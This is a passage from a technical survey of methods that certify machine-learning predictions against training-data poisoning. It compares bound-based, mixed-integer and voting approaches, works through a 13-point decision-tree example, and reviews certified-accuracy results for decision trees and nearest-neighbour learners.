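Only one of the paper's experiments tests removals. It trains logistic regression, a linear classifier, for ten steps on 3,000 artificial points that form two interlocking half-moons. Removals gave the tightest bounds of the four kinds of attack compared, and replacements gave the loosest. The paper maps the regions where AGT can certify predictions but doesn't report a certified accuracy for this experiment.

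The larger experiments concern altered data:

- **Electricity use.** A regression network with one hidden layer of 50 units learned from about two million household readings in batches of 10,000. The bounds on its average error remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter every point in a batch.
- **Handwritten digits.** A linear model trained for three steps on all 60,000 MNIST images, after a projection to 32 features. AGT computed bounds against changed labels in a few seconds. Levine and Feizi's defence needed 3,000 separately trained models and about 20 hours, but its certified accuracy was higher at every budget.
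- **Retinal scans.** A network already trained on other scans learned to recognise a new abnormality. Only its last layer changed, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed the abnormality. About 600 wrong labels per batch were needed before the certified accuracy fell to the accuracy the model had before this extra training. With changes to the images alone, shifts of just over 0.02 in about 500 scans had this effect.

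The retinal result means that if fewer than about 600 labels are wrong, the trainer can be sure that learning from the untrusted scans still improved accuracy on the test set.

AGT performs worst with several classes, because intervals give loose bounds on cross-entropy, the usual error measure for such problems. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of AGT gives useless bounds after a few training steps, especially with many classes.

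*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses the same parameter bounds, but to put an upper limit on how much worse a model can be expected to perform on new data than on its training data. Its experiments extend to training a classifier on top of a large language model, but not to training the language model itself.

### Tighter bounds from a solver

A mixed-integer program can exactly encode the relationships between quantities, which intervals do not preserve. It consists of variables, some of which must be whole numbers, constraints on those variables, and a quantity to maximise or minimise. A general-purpose solver searches for the best values that satisfy the constraints.

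*Abstract Gradient Training* gives such a program for removals. Let sᵢ be 1 if point i is missing and 0 otherwise, and let gᵢ be its gradient at the current step. The constraints are

Σ sᵢ ≤ n and new θ = θ − α × Σ (1 − sᵢ)gᵢ / (b − Σ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the whole training set and the other two over the current batch. The same sᵢ appears at every step, so a point missing from one step is missing from all of them. If every row has its own number, each permitted choice of the sᵢ corresponds to exactly one dataset in Δn(T).

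The paper tests its programs on changed labels instead of removals. The task was to bound the ten parameters of a classifier trained for 14 steps on 128 half-moon points, when the attacker may flip one label. Adding the widths of the ten parameter intervals gives the following totals:

| Method | Total width | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear relaxation | 207.7 | 157 |
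| Exact program | 15.3 | 3,240 |

The linear relaxation allows fractional values for the yes-or-no variables and replaces products of variables with linear bounds. The exact program gave intervals about 22 times narrower than AGT's, but took almost 1,500 times as long. There were only 128 possible flips, so the exact program's intervals could be checked by retraining for each flip. For each endpoint of every interval, at least one flip reached it.

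Even these exact intervals lose some information, because their box includes combinations of parameters that no single flip produces. As a result, a few predictions that no flip changes still fail the test.

### Encoding training and prediction together

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) remove this last approximation by encoding the attack, the training run and the final predictions in one mixed-integer program, so they don't need to bound the trained model with a box.

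| Part | Variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Whether the attacker changes each training point, and its new features and label | At most n points change |
| Training | The parameters, outputs and gradients at every step | Each step follows from the one before |
| Prediction | The predicted class of each test input | The class matches the final model's score |

Whole-number variables act as switches. For example, if the attacker can shift a feature x by at most ε, the altered feature must lie between x − εs and x + εs, where s is the switch, so the feature keeps its original value when s = 0. Other switches record which units of a neural network are active. Many constraints multiply two variables, such as a parameter and a unit's output, because the attack affects both. These products make the program much harder to solve than a linear one.

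The solver maximises the attacker's goal, such as the number of wrong predictions on a test set. It splits the problem into cases by fixing some of the switches, and computes an upper limit for each case by solving a relaxed version of it. It discards any case whose limit is no better than the best attack found so far.

The search thus produces an actual attack and an upper limit on the number of errors any attack can cause. For example, if the best attack so far causes 8 errors on 40 test inputs and the limit is 12, the worst-case accuracy is between 70% and 80%. When the two numbers meet, the worst-case accuracy is known exactly. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate. For a program about one input, the solver eventually certifies or falsifies the prediction, and returns "unknown" only if it reaches a time limit.

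Sosnin and colleagues consider attackers who alter points within limits or replace them with others. Their program requires a replacement for every point removed, so it doesn't directly describe Δn(T). The removal constraints above would solve this, but neither paper reports an experiment with them.

The program can describe neural networks, but all the experiments use linear models, with a limit of one hour per problem:

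- **Iris.** The model had 80 training points from a flower dataset, and the attacker could replace eight of them. Tighter limits on the variables, together with a search that retrains the model on promising attacks, greatly reduced the time needed to prove the best attack optimal.
- **Diabetes.** The model predicted disease progression from 320 patient records. The attacker could shift 50 of the labels by up to 0.5 each. The solver found the most damaging attack on training, which made the model's error oscillate instead of settling.
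- **Half-moons.** The model had 100 training points, and the attacker could flip labels. The solver proved its answer optimal for up to five flips. From six onwards, it returned only a limit.

For the half-moons, the gain over brute force is small. Sosnin and colleagues' search can try every set of up to about four flips, so the solver extends the exact results by roughly one flip. The diabetes result is more impressive, since there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 50 of the 320 labels, and each chosen label can shift by any amount up to 0.5. On all three datasets, earlier methods based on relaxations, including AGT, certified no test predictions. These methods do better on larger datasets, where each point has less influence, but the exact program can't yet handle datasets of that size.

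Better solvers may extend these limits, but *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that finding the exact robustness to label changes is NP-complete even for linear classifiers.

### An exact method for very wide networks

Some learners have enough structure that the general solver isn't needed. As a neural network's layers become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to training a kernel method, which compares each input with the training points using a fixed similarity function. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that, with two classes and strong enough regularisation (a penalty that limits how closely the model fits the data), the prediction reduces to a weighted vote over the training labels, where each label's weight is the similarity between its training point and the input. These weights don't depend on the labels.

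Suppose four points contribute 5, 3, 1 and −2 to the score of the predicted class. The total is 7, and the prediction changes when the total becomes negative. Flipping the label of the first point turns 5 into −5 and the total into −3, so one flip is enough. In general, sorting the contributions and flipping the largest first gives the smallest number of flips.

The same reasoning works for removals, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues consider only label flips. Their condition on the regularisation still holds when points are missing, so removing a point subtracts its contribution. Removing the first point in the example leaves 2, and removing the second as well leaves −1. The prediction is therefore robust to one removal but not to two. The reasoning assumes that the similarity function doesn't depend on the points that may be missing, which would be false if the trainer had learned the features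 from the same data.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, an extended version of the method still certified some correct predictions at 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set. It certified more than the earlier version of AGT did for a linear model on the same features. But the equivalence is only approximate for a network of finite width, so the result is not an exact certificate for that network.

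### Splitting the data among many voters

Another approach is to change the learner to make certification easy. The trainer divides the data into k parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. If each point's part doesn't depend on the other points, removing a point or flipping its label affects only one model. As in Jia and colleagues' nearest-neighbour certificate, the prediction can withstand about half as many changes as the winner's lead in votes, which here means at most k/2. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for CIFAR-10 in which 1,000 models kept a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 label flips. However, the trainer must build and run all 1,000 models, and each learns from only 50 of the 50,000 images. Accuracy can fall sharply when labels are scarce. On Cora-ML, a network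 of linked nodes in seven classes, Gosch and colleagues found that splitting the labels among 80 models reduced accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. Their own method recovers much of this loss by adding predicted labels to each part. The certificate applies only to the vote, not to a single model trained on all the data.

Voting can also be combined with a certificate for each model. The usual calculation assumes that one poisoned label is enough to change a model's vote. If a proof shows that a model can withstand 19 label flips, an attacker needs at least 20 to change its vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use such proofs to calculate the fewest flips that could change the overall result. With one kind of very wide network on CIFAR-10, a vote among ten models withstood a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for a vote among 1,000. Each of the ten models was trained on 5,000 images instead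 of 50, which made it harder for a few bad labels to change its vote.

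## Where precision is lost in a 13-point example

The 13-point dataset is small enough to compare Antidote's intervals with the exact answer. Drews and colleagues use it, with the input 5 and up to two removals, to explain why their method works. They observe that x ≤ 10 remains a best split whichever two points are missing, and that white then makes up at least 5/7 of the left side. Both statements are correct, but the paper's definitions give bounds that are too loose to prove the prediction of white robust. The paper calculates the scores of x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11 only on the full data. The score ranges below come from applying its definitions by hand to a tree with a single split.

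With two classes the score has a simple form. A side with w white and b black points contributes its size times its Gini impurity, which simplifies to

2wb / (w + b).

### The exact answer

The right side of x ≤ 10 has only black points, so the score depends on three counts: white points removed from the left, black points removed from the left, and points removed from the right. With at most two removals, these counts have ten possible combinations, or count vectors, which cover all 92 datasets.

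| Missing points | Datasets | Score of x ≤ 10 | White share on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3.11 | 7/9 |
| one right | 4 | 3.11 | 7/9 |
| two right | 6 | 3.11 | 7/9 |
| one left white | 7 | 3.00 | 6/8 |
| one left white, one right | 28 | 3.00 | 6/8 |
| two left white | 21 | 2.86 | 5/7 |
| one left black | 2 | 1.75 | 7/8 |
| one left black, one right | 8 | 1.75 | 7/8 |
| one left white, one left black | 14 | 1.71 | 6/7 |
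| two left black | 1 | 0 | 7/7 |

The score of x ≤ 10 is therefore never above 3.11. Seven of the other eleven splits, x ≤ 0 to x ≤ 7 and x ≤ 13, never score below 3.43, so they cannot win on any dataset. The remaining four need a closer look:

- x ≤ 11 and x ≤ 12 move one or two black points to the mostly white left side. This raises the score of the left side, and the right side scores 0 either way.
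- x ≤ 8 and x ≤ 9 move one or two white points to the right, where at least two black points remain. This adds at least 1.33 on the right and saves less than 0.5 on the left.

The exception is when the points that would move are missing. For example, without the point at 11, x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11 divide the data identically, so they tie. The learner therefore picks x ≤ 10 or an equivalent split in every dataset. The input 5 goes left, where white has a majority in every row of the table, so the prediction is robust at n = 2.

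### What Antidote computes

With the tighter class probabilities, the left side of x ≤ 10 has an impurity in [0, 4/7] and a size in [7, 9], so its contribution lies in [0, 5.14]. The right side contributes 0. The table shows the same calculation for all 12 splits, along with the true range over the datasets that each split divides.

| Split | Antidote's interval | True range | Points left for input 5 |
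|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | [3.00, 10.40] | [4.20, 5.83] | 7 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 1 | [2.67, 12.15] | [4.80, 6.45] | 6 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 2 | [2.25, 13.81] | [4.44, 6.33] | 5 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 3 | [1.71, 11.35] | [3.75, 5.94] | 4 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 4 | [1.33, 13.78] | [4.00, 6.40] | 4 white, 4 black |
| x ≤ 7 | [0.80, 12.72] | [3.43, 6.10] | 4 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 8 | [0, 11.60] | [2.67, 5.52] | 5 white, 2 black |
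| x ≤ 9 | [0, 8.67] | [1.60, 4.60] | 6 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 10 | [0, 5.14] | [0, 3.11] | 7 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 11 | [1.25, 6.56] | [1.75, 4.20] | 7 white, 3 black |
| x ≤ 12 | [2.22, 11.60] | [3.11, 5.09] | 7 white, 4 black |
| x ≤ 13 | [3.00, 10.40] | [4.20, 5.83] | 7 white, 5 black |

Every interval starts at or below 3.00, which is less than the smallest upper end, 5.14. Antidote therefore keeps all 12 splits, although seven of them are never best.

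One of those seven unnecessary splits is x ≤ 4. The input 5 fails this test and goes right, to four white and four black points with a budget of 2. Removing one white point would give black a majority, so the result is "unknown". Keeping the cases separate does not help, because a proof requires every case to give white. Replacing x ≤ 4 with x ≤ 5 does not help either. It divides the training points the same way but sends the input left, where there are three white and two black points. The other six splits also prevent a proof, because white leads by at most two points in each. If Antidote merges all 12 cases, it ends with all 13 points and a budget of 9, and the white probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

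The proof also fails with a smaller budget. At n = 1, the interval for x ≤ 10 ends at 3.94 and the one for x ≤ 4 starts at 3.57, so Antidote keeps x ≤ 4 and again returns "unknown". Meyer and colleagues use the same formula for the score, and their tool would also keep x ≤ 4.

### The budget counts twice

For each split, Antidote allows each side the full budget of two removals. With the split x ≤ 10, there are 46 ways to remove up to two of the nine points on the left, and 11 ways to remove up to two of the four on the right. The score interval therefore has to cover 46 × 11 = 506 pairs of left and right subsets. Only 92 of these pairs come from a dataset with at most two removals. The other 414 are missing three or four points in total.

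The extra pairs cause no loss of precision for x ≤ 10, because removals on the right do not affect its score, but they do for x ≤ 4. The left side of x ≤ 4 scores 0 if both black points are removed, and the right side has its lowest score, 2.67, if two points of the same colour are removed. Reaching both scores takes four removals. With only two, the lowest total is 4.00, which comes from removing both black points on the left.

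Meyer and colleagues describe a related effect in deeper trees. If 0.1% of the data is suspect and the first split divides the data in half, their analysis allows for 0.2% in each half. This is possible on the side that the input takes, since all the suspect points may be there. But they can't all be on both sides, so the analysis over-approximates when a calculation uses both sides at once, as the score does.

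### Linked quantities

Interval arithmetic also loosens the bounds on each side's score. It treats p and 1 − p as unrelated, so the upper bound on impurity for the left side of x ≤ 10 is 0.57 instead of 0.41. Antidote then multiplies this bound by the largest possible size, nine points, although the highest impurity occurs only when seven points remain. Using exact impurities would lower the score's upper bound from 5.14 to 3.67, and also linking impurity to size would lower it to the true maximum of 3.11.

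The score for the right side of x ≤ 4 is at least 2.67, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.33.

Fixing only one of these problems is not enough. In the table below, "shared budget" means trying each way to divide two removals between the sides, applying interval arithmetic to each, and taking the widest result. "Exact sides" means using the true range of each side's score, but allowing each side the full budget of two removals.

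| Calculation | Highest score of x ≤ 10 | Lowest score of x ≤ 4 | Splits kept | Separate cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote | 5.14 | 1.33 | all 12 | unknown |
| Shared budget | 5.14 | 3.57 | all 12 | unknown |
| Exact sides | 3.11 | 2.67 | 8 | unknown |
| Both | 3.11 | 4.00 | 5 | certified |

With exact sides alone, x ≤ 3, x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 7 still remain. With both repairs, only x ≤ 8 to x ≤ 12 remain. All five send the input 5 left, where white points outnumber black by at least three, more than the budget of 2. Antidote with separate cases would then certify the prediction. The merged version still would not, because its single pair would hold seven white and four black points with a budget of 6, enough to remove most of the white points.

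### Why x ≤ 11 survives

The true range of scores for x ≤ 11 starts at 1.75, below the 3.11 that x ≤ 10 can reach, so even exact ranges cannot exclude x ≤ 11. But these two scores come from different datasets. The split x ≤ 11 scores 1.75 when, for instance, the points at 0 and 4 are missing, and on that dataset x ≤ 10 scores 0. The split x ≤ 10 scores 3.11 only when no point is missing from the left.

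Subtracting the two exact ranges leaves open that x ≤ 11 beats x ≤ 10 by up to 1.36. If both scores come from the same dataset, x ≤ 11 is never better, and x ≤ 10 leads by between 0 and 1.75. The exact ranges for x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 4 are 0.89 apart, but when both are scored on the same dataset, x ≤ 10 always wins by at least 1.96.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* uses this idea to compare the outputs of a neural network. In its example, the first output is 2 + ε₁ and the second is 4 + ε₁ + ε₂, where each ε lies between −1 and 1. Their intervals, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap. But the second minus the first is 2 + ε₂, which lies in [1, 3], so the second output is always larger.

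Bounding the difference would still not exclude x ≤ 11 by itself, because it ties with x ≤ 10 when the training point at 11 is missing. The learner may then pick either split, so a sound tool has to allow for both. The input 5 gets the same prediction either way, because it is on the same side of both thresholds and keeps the same training points. The prediction for the input 11 depends on the split, since x ≤ 10 sends it right, to three black points, while x ≤ 11 sends it left, to a white majority.

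This suggests a stricter rule for dropping a split. A tool can ignore x ≤ 11 if it proves that x ≤ 10 never scores worse, that the two tie only when they divide the remaining points identically, and that the input is on the same side of both. It can drop x ≤ 8, x ≤ 9 and x ≤ 12 for the same reasons. Only x ≤ 10 is left, so the tool has nothing to merge and can certify white from a single pair, consisting of nine points and a budget of 2.

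Comparing splits on different datasets adds nothing at n = 2 to the five splits that can be best or tie, but at n = 3 it adds x ≤ 3. The lowest score of x ≤ 3 is then 2.86, which is below 3.11, so comparing exact ranges keeps this split. But x ≤ 3 reaches that score only when the point at 0 and two of the white points from 7 to 10 are missing, and x ≤ 10 scores 1.67 on those datasets. No dataset with up to three removals makes x ≤ 3 the best split.

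At n = 3, the prediction for input 5 is robust, but even a perfect list of possible splits is not enough to prove it. If three of the four black points above 10 are missing, x ≤ 0 ties with x ≤ 10. Under x ≤ 0, the input goes right, to seven white and two black points, so the prediction is still white. But the pair for that branch has seven white and five black points with a budget of 3, which does not guarantee white. To prove robustness, the tool would also have to record that x ≤ 0 can be chosen only when three of the black points above 10 are missing.

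### The cost of more precise scores

Both repairs in the earlier table can be made without listing datasets, because a split's score depends only on how many points of each class are on each side. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) uses the same fact to speed up an attack that changes training labels. With two classes, changing one label can affect a split in only four ways, depending on whether the point was white or black and whether it is on the left or the right. In the paper's example, a split's information gain (a measure of quality, where higher is better) goes from 0.16 to 0.05, 0.07, 0.31 or 0.44, depending on which of the four changes occurs. The attack uses such values to find points whose labels can change without affecting the best split at a node, so it doesn't have to retrain the whole tree for each one.

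For removals, the same four groups give at most 15 count vectors at n = 2 and about 814,000 at n = 64. That is far fewer than the number of datasets, but still many for a calculation that the tool repeats for every split.

With Gini impurity, a tool can avoid even this. Removing a point never raises the score of a split, so the highest score is the one on the full data. The score is also a concave function of the four counts, so spreading the removals over several groups never gives a lower score than the best way of concentrating them. To find the lowest score, the tool only has to try removals that empty one group before starting on the next, until n points are gone. It has at most 24 orders to try, and these reduce to four different removals if every group has at least n points. For x ≤ 4 at n = 2, removing two white points from the left gives 5.33, two black points from the left give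 4.00, and two points of either colour from the right give 5.07. The lowest of these, 4.00, is the true minimum.

Exact score ranges would therefore add little to Antidote's running time per split, and in this example they reduce the number of cases from 12 to five.

Comparing two splits on the same dataset takes more computation. The difference between two concave functions need not be concave, so the shortcut no longer works. The tool also needs separate counts for every region the two splits create. The splits x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 10 divide the points into those up to 4, those from 7 to 10, and those above 10. At n = 2, these three regions give 15 count vectors. At n = 64, two thresholds on one feature can require about 131 million count vectors. Splits on two different features create four regions and can require about 12 billion. Tracking all 12 splits of the example at once would put every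 training point in its own region, so there would again be 92 count vectors, one for each possible dataset.

A tool could instead bound the difference approximately, with zonotopes or with polyhedra, which describe a set by linear inequalities. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* notes that polyhedra require a linear-programming solver for such comparisons, and that limiting how many unknowns a zonotope shares saves time but loses precision. Meyer and colleagues also suggest replacing intervals with a richer description.

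Another option is to look for splits that need no such comparison. *FUTURE* (2025) describes a method by Schelter and colleagues for deleting people's data from a trained model quickly, without retraining. The method identifies splits that stay the same when a limited number of training points are removed. A certification tool could use a similar test to follow a single branch at stable splits and make the computationally intensive comparisons only at the others. Calzavara and colleagues point out that a single changed point is more likely to alter the best split at a deeper node, where fewer points remain, so stable splits should be more common near the top of a tree.

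## How many predictions have been certified, and at what cost

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets, with trees of depth 1 to 4.

| Dataset | Training points | Test inputs | Features | Accuracy at depth 1 | Accuracy at depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower species) | 120 | 30 | 4 | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Mammographic Masses | 664 | 166 | 5 | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 456 | 113 | 30 | 91.2% | 94.7% |
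| Ones and sevens, black and white | 13,007 | 100 | 784 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Ones and sevens, grey levels | 13,007 | 100 | 784 | 95.6% | 98.7% |

Both digit datasets contain the same images. Because proofs on them are slow, Drews and colleagues tried to certify only 100 of the 2,163 test digits, chosen at random and kept the same throughout. Each time they doubled the budget, they tried only the inputs that Antidote had certified at the previous budget. An attempt failed if the final bounds were inconclusive, the run exhausted the computer's 160 GB of memory, or it took more than an hour. In the overall results, an input counts as certified if Antidote succeeded either when merging alternative splits or when keeping them separate.

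With grey-level pixels and trees of depth 2, Antidote certified 38 of the 100 digits at n = 64, about 0.5% of the training set. Each proof took about 800 seconds on average and covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible datasets. In a separate example, Antidote certified one image of a seven at n = 192, or 1.5% of the training set, in about 90 seconds.

### The price of separate cases

The black-and-white digits give the clearest comparison between the two versions. At depth 3 and n = 64, keeping the cases separate certified 52 digits, compared with 15 when they were merged. But the separate version took 32 seconds per digit on average and used 1,650 MB of memory, while the merged version took 0.7 seconds and used 150 MB.

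The cost of separate cases rises steeply with depth. For the same digits and budget, the average times were:

| Depth | Tree accuracy | Seconds per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 97.4% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 97.8% | 32 |
| 4 | 98.3% | 933 |

Going from depth 2 to depth 4 improves the tree's accuracy by less than one percentage point but makes the analysis almost 1,900 times slower. On Mammographic Masses, accuracy falls from 83.1% at depth 2 to 80.7% at depth 4. A user who needs proofs therefore has a good reason to prefer a shallow tree.

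At depth 4 and n = 128, the separate version ran out of time on every digit it tried, while the merged version certified one. On the 14 other digits it had certified at n = 64, the merged version finished in under a second on average, but its bounds were too loose to certify them. Across all the experiments, 95% of merged runs took less than 20 seconds and the longest took 232 seconds. Drews and colleagues warn that these figures favour the merged version, because it failed earlier on many inputs and so never attempted the larger budgets at which the separate version was slowest.

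Digits with grey-level pixels are much harder to certify than black-and-white ones because they allow far more splits. At depth 3, the separate version timed out on every grey-level digit with a budget of 0.05% of the training set, or about six points. The number of training points matters less than the number of splits. With 0.5% of the data removed at depth 3, the breast cancer data took 26 seconds per input and the black-and-white digits took 32, although the digits have 28 times as many training points and a correspondingly larger budget. The breast cancer data is slow for its size because it has 30 real-valued features, each with many possible thresholds.

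### A later version on larger datasets

Meyer and colleagues ran their extension of Antidote, with separate cases, on the black-and-white digits and three new datasets. COMPAS concerns whether defendants reoffend, Adult Income whether people earn above a threshold, and Drug Consumption whether people use a drug. For each dataset, Meyer and colleagues chose the smallest tree depth at which adding another level would improve accuracy by at most one percentage point.

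They report no experiment on removals alone, but in one series the attacker may add fake points, and up to the same number of genuine points may be missing. Each certificate in that series also covers the removal family, since the number of missing points may be zero. The share of test inputs certified, given in the table, is therefore a lower bound on the share that are robust to removing the fake points.

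| Dataset | Training points | Depth | 0.1% fake, 0.1% missing | 0.2% fake, 0.2% missing | 0.5% fake, 0.5% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 85.1% |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 1 | 52.9% | 43.2% | 9.3% |
| Ones and sevens | 13,007 | 2 | 93% | 88% | 68% |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 2 | 72.8% | 68.3% | out of memory |

For the digits, 0.5% of the training points is 65 points, so at least 68% of the predictions at depth 2 stay the same when up to 65 points are removed. Drews and colleagues allowed about as many removals when they certified 52 of 100 predictions at depth 3.

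Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets mainly to how well a single split separates the classes. The best first split has a normalised cost of 0.45 on COMPAS, 0.35 on Drug Consumption and 0.30 on Adult Income, where lower is better. This explains why COMPAS does worst, but not why Drug Consumption does better than Adult Income. The reason may be that the Adult Income tree is one level deeper, which makes the analysis less precise.

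Memory was the limiting factor on the Adult Income dataset. When up to 0.1% of the labels could be wrong, a proof attempt took 0.6 seconds and 0.01 GB. At 0.6%, it took 5,200 seconds and 60 GB of the 96 GB available. The other datasets typically needed less than a tenth of a second per input. Adult Income has 22,100 distinct feature values, compared with 53 for COMPAS and 219 for Drug Consumption, and each value adds a split for Antidote to evaluate.

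### Nearest neighbours checked by enumeration

These figures don't show how many of the uncertified predictions were robust. Li and colleagues checked this in their 2023 study of nearest-neighbour learners by retraining on every reduced dataset where the data was small enough. They compared the results with those of Jia and colleagues' certificate for fixed K and their own 2022 and 2023 methods. Of these three methods, only the 2023 one searches for counterexamples.

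They first poisoned the data by inserting a random number of altered copies of training points, up to n. The learner chose K by ten-fold cross-validation. Enumeration had a time limit of two hours per input, and the other methods had 30 minutes. Each cell below gives the number of inputs certified, falsified and unknown, in that order.

| Data | Test inputs | Enumeration | 2022 method | 2023 method |
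|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, n = 1 | 15 | 15 / 0 / 0 | 14 / 0 / 1 | 15 / 0 / 0 |
| Iris, n = 2 | 15 | 14 / 1 / 0 | 13 / 0 / 2 | 14 / 1 / 0 |
| Iris, n = 3 | 15 | 0 / 1 / 14 | 11 / 0 / 4 | 13 / 1 / 1 |
| Digits, n = 1 | 180 | 0 / 1 / 179 | 172 / 0 / 8 | 179 / 1 / 0 |

The paper's text gives 11 as the number of flowers the 2022 method certified at n = 2, but its table gives 13 for n = 2 and 11 for n = 3. The figure of 13 fits the accuracy of 93.3%, or 14 out of 15, that Li and colleagues reported for n = 2 when they presented the method. The fourteenth correct result would be the one non-robust flower, which the method was right not to certify.

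Where enumeration finished, the 2023 method gave the same totals in far less time. At n = 2 on Iris, enumeration took 3,086 seconds per input, while the 2023 method took 5 seconds. At n = 3 there are 410,176 possible datasets, and enumeration at the same speed would take more than a day and a half per input. On Digits, a dataset of small handwritten numerals with 1,617 training points, enumeration reached the two-hour limit on 179 of the 180 inputs. It was probably close to finishing, since the 2022 presentation lists its full running time on the same data as 8,032 seconds, about 14 minutes over the limit.

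At a budget of one, the 2022 method left eight digits unknown, and the 2023 method proved seven of them robust. Most of the 2022 method's failures to certify therefore came from limits in its analysis, since the predictions were robust.

### Larger budgets

The pattern reverses at large budgets. Li and colleagues also ran the methods with budgets of 0.3% to 2% of the training set and added four larger datasets. HAR contains smartphone measurements of human activities, Letter contains printed capitals, and MNIST here includes all ten digits. The first three results columns are for the 2023 method.

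| Dataset | n | Certified | Falsified | Unknown | Unknown, 2022 method | Unknown, fixed K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Digits | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19.4% | 100% |
| HAR | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Letter | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| MNIST | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 90.0% |

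Li and colleagues emphasise how few inputs their 2023 method leaves unresolved, but the table also shows that the 2022 method certified almost exactly as many inputs as the 2023 method on the five datasets other than Iris. Nearly all the inputs the 2022 method left unknown turned out to be fragile, including 23 of the 25 percentage points on MNIST and all 64 on CIFAR10. At these budgets, the label-count analysis loses very little precision. The search for counterexamples mainly changed "unknown" to "falsified" and added few proofs.

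The search is also slow. The 2023 method averaged 47 seconds per MNIST image, so all 10,000 test images would take more than five days. On CIFAR10, it averaged 558 seconds per image. In the 2022 presentation, the older method processed all 10,000 MNIST test images in 16 minutes. It can do this because it narrows the values of K once and reuses the result for every input.

A larger n can make the search easier. On MNIST, the 2023 method left 10% of inputs unknown at n = 1 but only 2% at n = 180. When n is large, many possible removals often change the label, and the search soon finds one, whereas at small n there may be few or none, and the method has to rule out every candidate before it can certify the input.

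The results for fixed K make the method look weaker than it is. To certify a prediction against 16 changes, Jia and colleagues' formula requires the winning label to lead by at least 32 votes, which is impossible when K is less than 32. The certificate also covers added and altered points, which a test on removals alone doesn't measure.

### Why letters are fragile and digits are not

Letter and MNIST have almost the same removal budget, 190 and 180 points, but Li and colleagues falsified 94.4% of predictions on Letter and certified 75% on MNIST. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of training points in each class. Letter has 18,999 points in 26 classes, an average of 731 per letter, while MNIST has 60,000 points in ten classes, an average of 6,000 per digit. The budget is enough to remove 26% of the examples of a typical letter but only 3% of those of a typical digit.

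At K = 1, a prediction can be certified only if the nearest n + 1 points all share a label. For a prediction of "A", the nearest 191 points must all be As, more than a quarter of all the As in the data. A single B among those 191 points gives a counterexample, unless removing the other points changes K. For an MNIST prediction, the nearest 181 images must all show the same digit, and the data has about 6,000 images of each digit.

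Large values of K cause a further problem on Letter. The candidates for K go up to 1,899, a tenth of the training set, but the average letter has only 731 examples, so most of the voters at that K must have some other label. This could stop the quick check from certifying a prediction, but it can't by itself explain the falsified predictions, because each of those has an actual reduced dataset that changes it. The 2023 method found these counterexamples in an average of 4 seconds per input.

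Class size is only part of the explanation. CIFAR10 has 5,000 images per class, and its budget of 150 is again 3% of a class, but 64% of its predictions are fragile. Photographs of different classes, such as cats and dogs, probably overlap more in feature space than handwritten digits do, so fewer inputs have a large neighbourhood with a single label.

### What a failed proof means for trees

Drews and colleagues did not search for counterexamples, so their figures don't show how many of the uncertified predictions were fragile. They do explain why Antidote could prove very little about Iris at depth 1. One of the tree's two leaves contains equal numbers of two species, and removing a single point breaks the tie, so any prediction from that leaf really is fragile. A second split separates the two species and makes the predictions more stable, even though deeper trees are usually harder to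 certify.

Meyer and colleagues also tested 100 COMPAS inputs by random search. For each budget, they made 10,000 altered datasets by flipping labels at random, trained a tree on each, and checked whether any prediction changed.

| Labels that may be wrong | Certified | Counterexample found | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (23 labels) | 9.3% | 4% | 86.7% |
| 1% (46 labels) | 3.0% | 15% | 82.0% |
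| 3% (139 labels) | 0% | 32% | 68.0% |

The last column is an upper limit on how many robust predictions the tool missed. The limit is probably very loose, because random flips are a weak attack. Suppose an input's leaf holds 1,020 points of one class and 980 of the other. Flipping 21 labels in the larger class changes the prediction. But 23 flips spread at random over all 4,629 training points would hit only about ten in that leaf, roughly five from each class, and their effects would mostly cancel. Ten thousand random attempts would almost certainly miss this attack. Meyer and colleagues recommend developing a more intelligent search.

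They also used the counterexamples to check whether differences in certification rates between demographic groups came from the data or from the tool. With up to 0.4% of labels wrong, the tool certified 50.4% of predictions about White women in COMPAS, 38.8% of those about White men and none of those about Black people. With up to 3% wrong, the random search found counterexamples for 50% of Black women and 37% of Black men, against 29% of White women and 27% of White men. This supports their view that the difference between Black and White people is in the data. But the difference between White women and White men doesn't appear in the search, so it may come from the tool's analysis or from the small sample.

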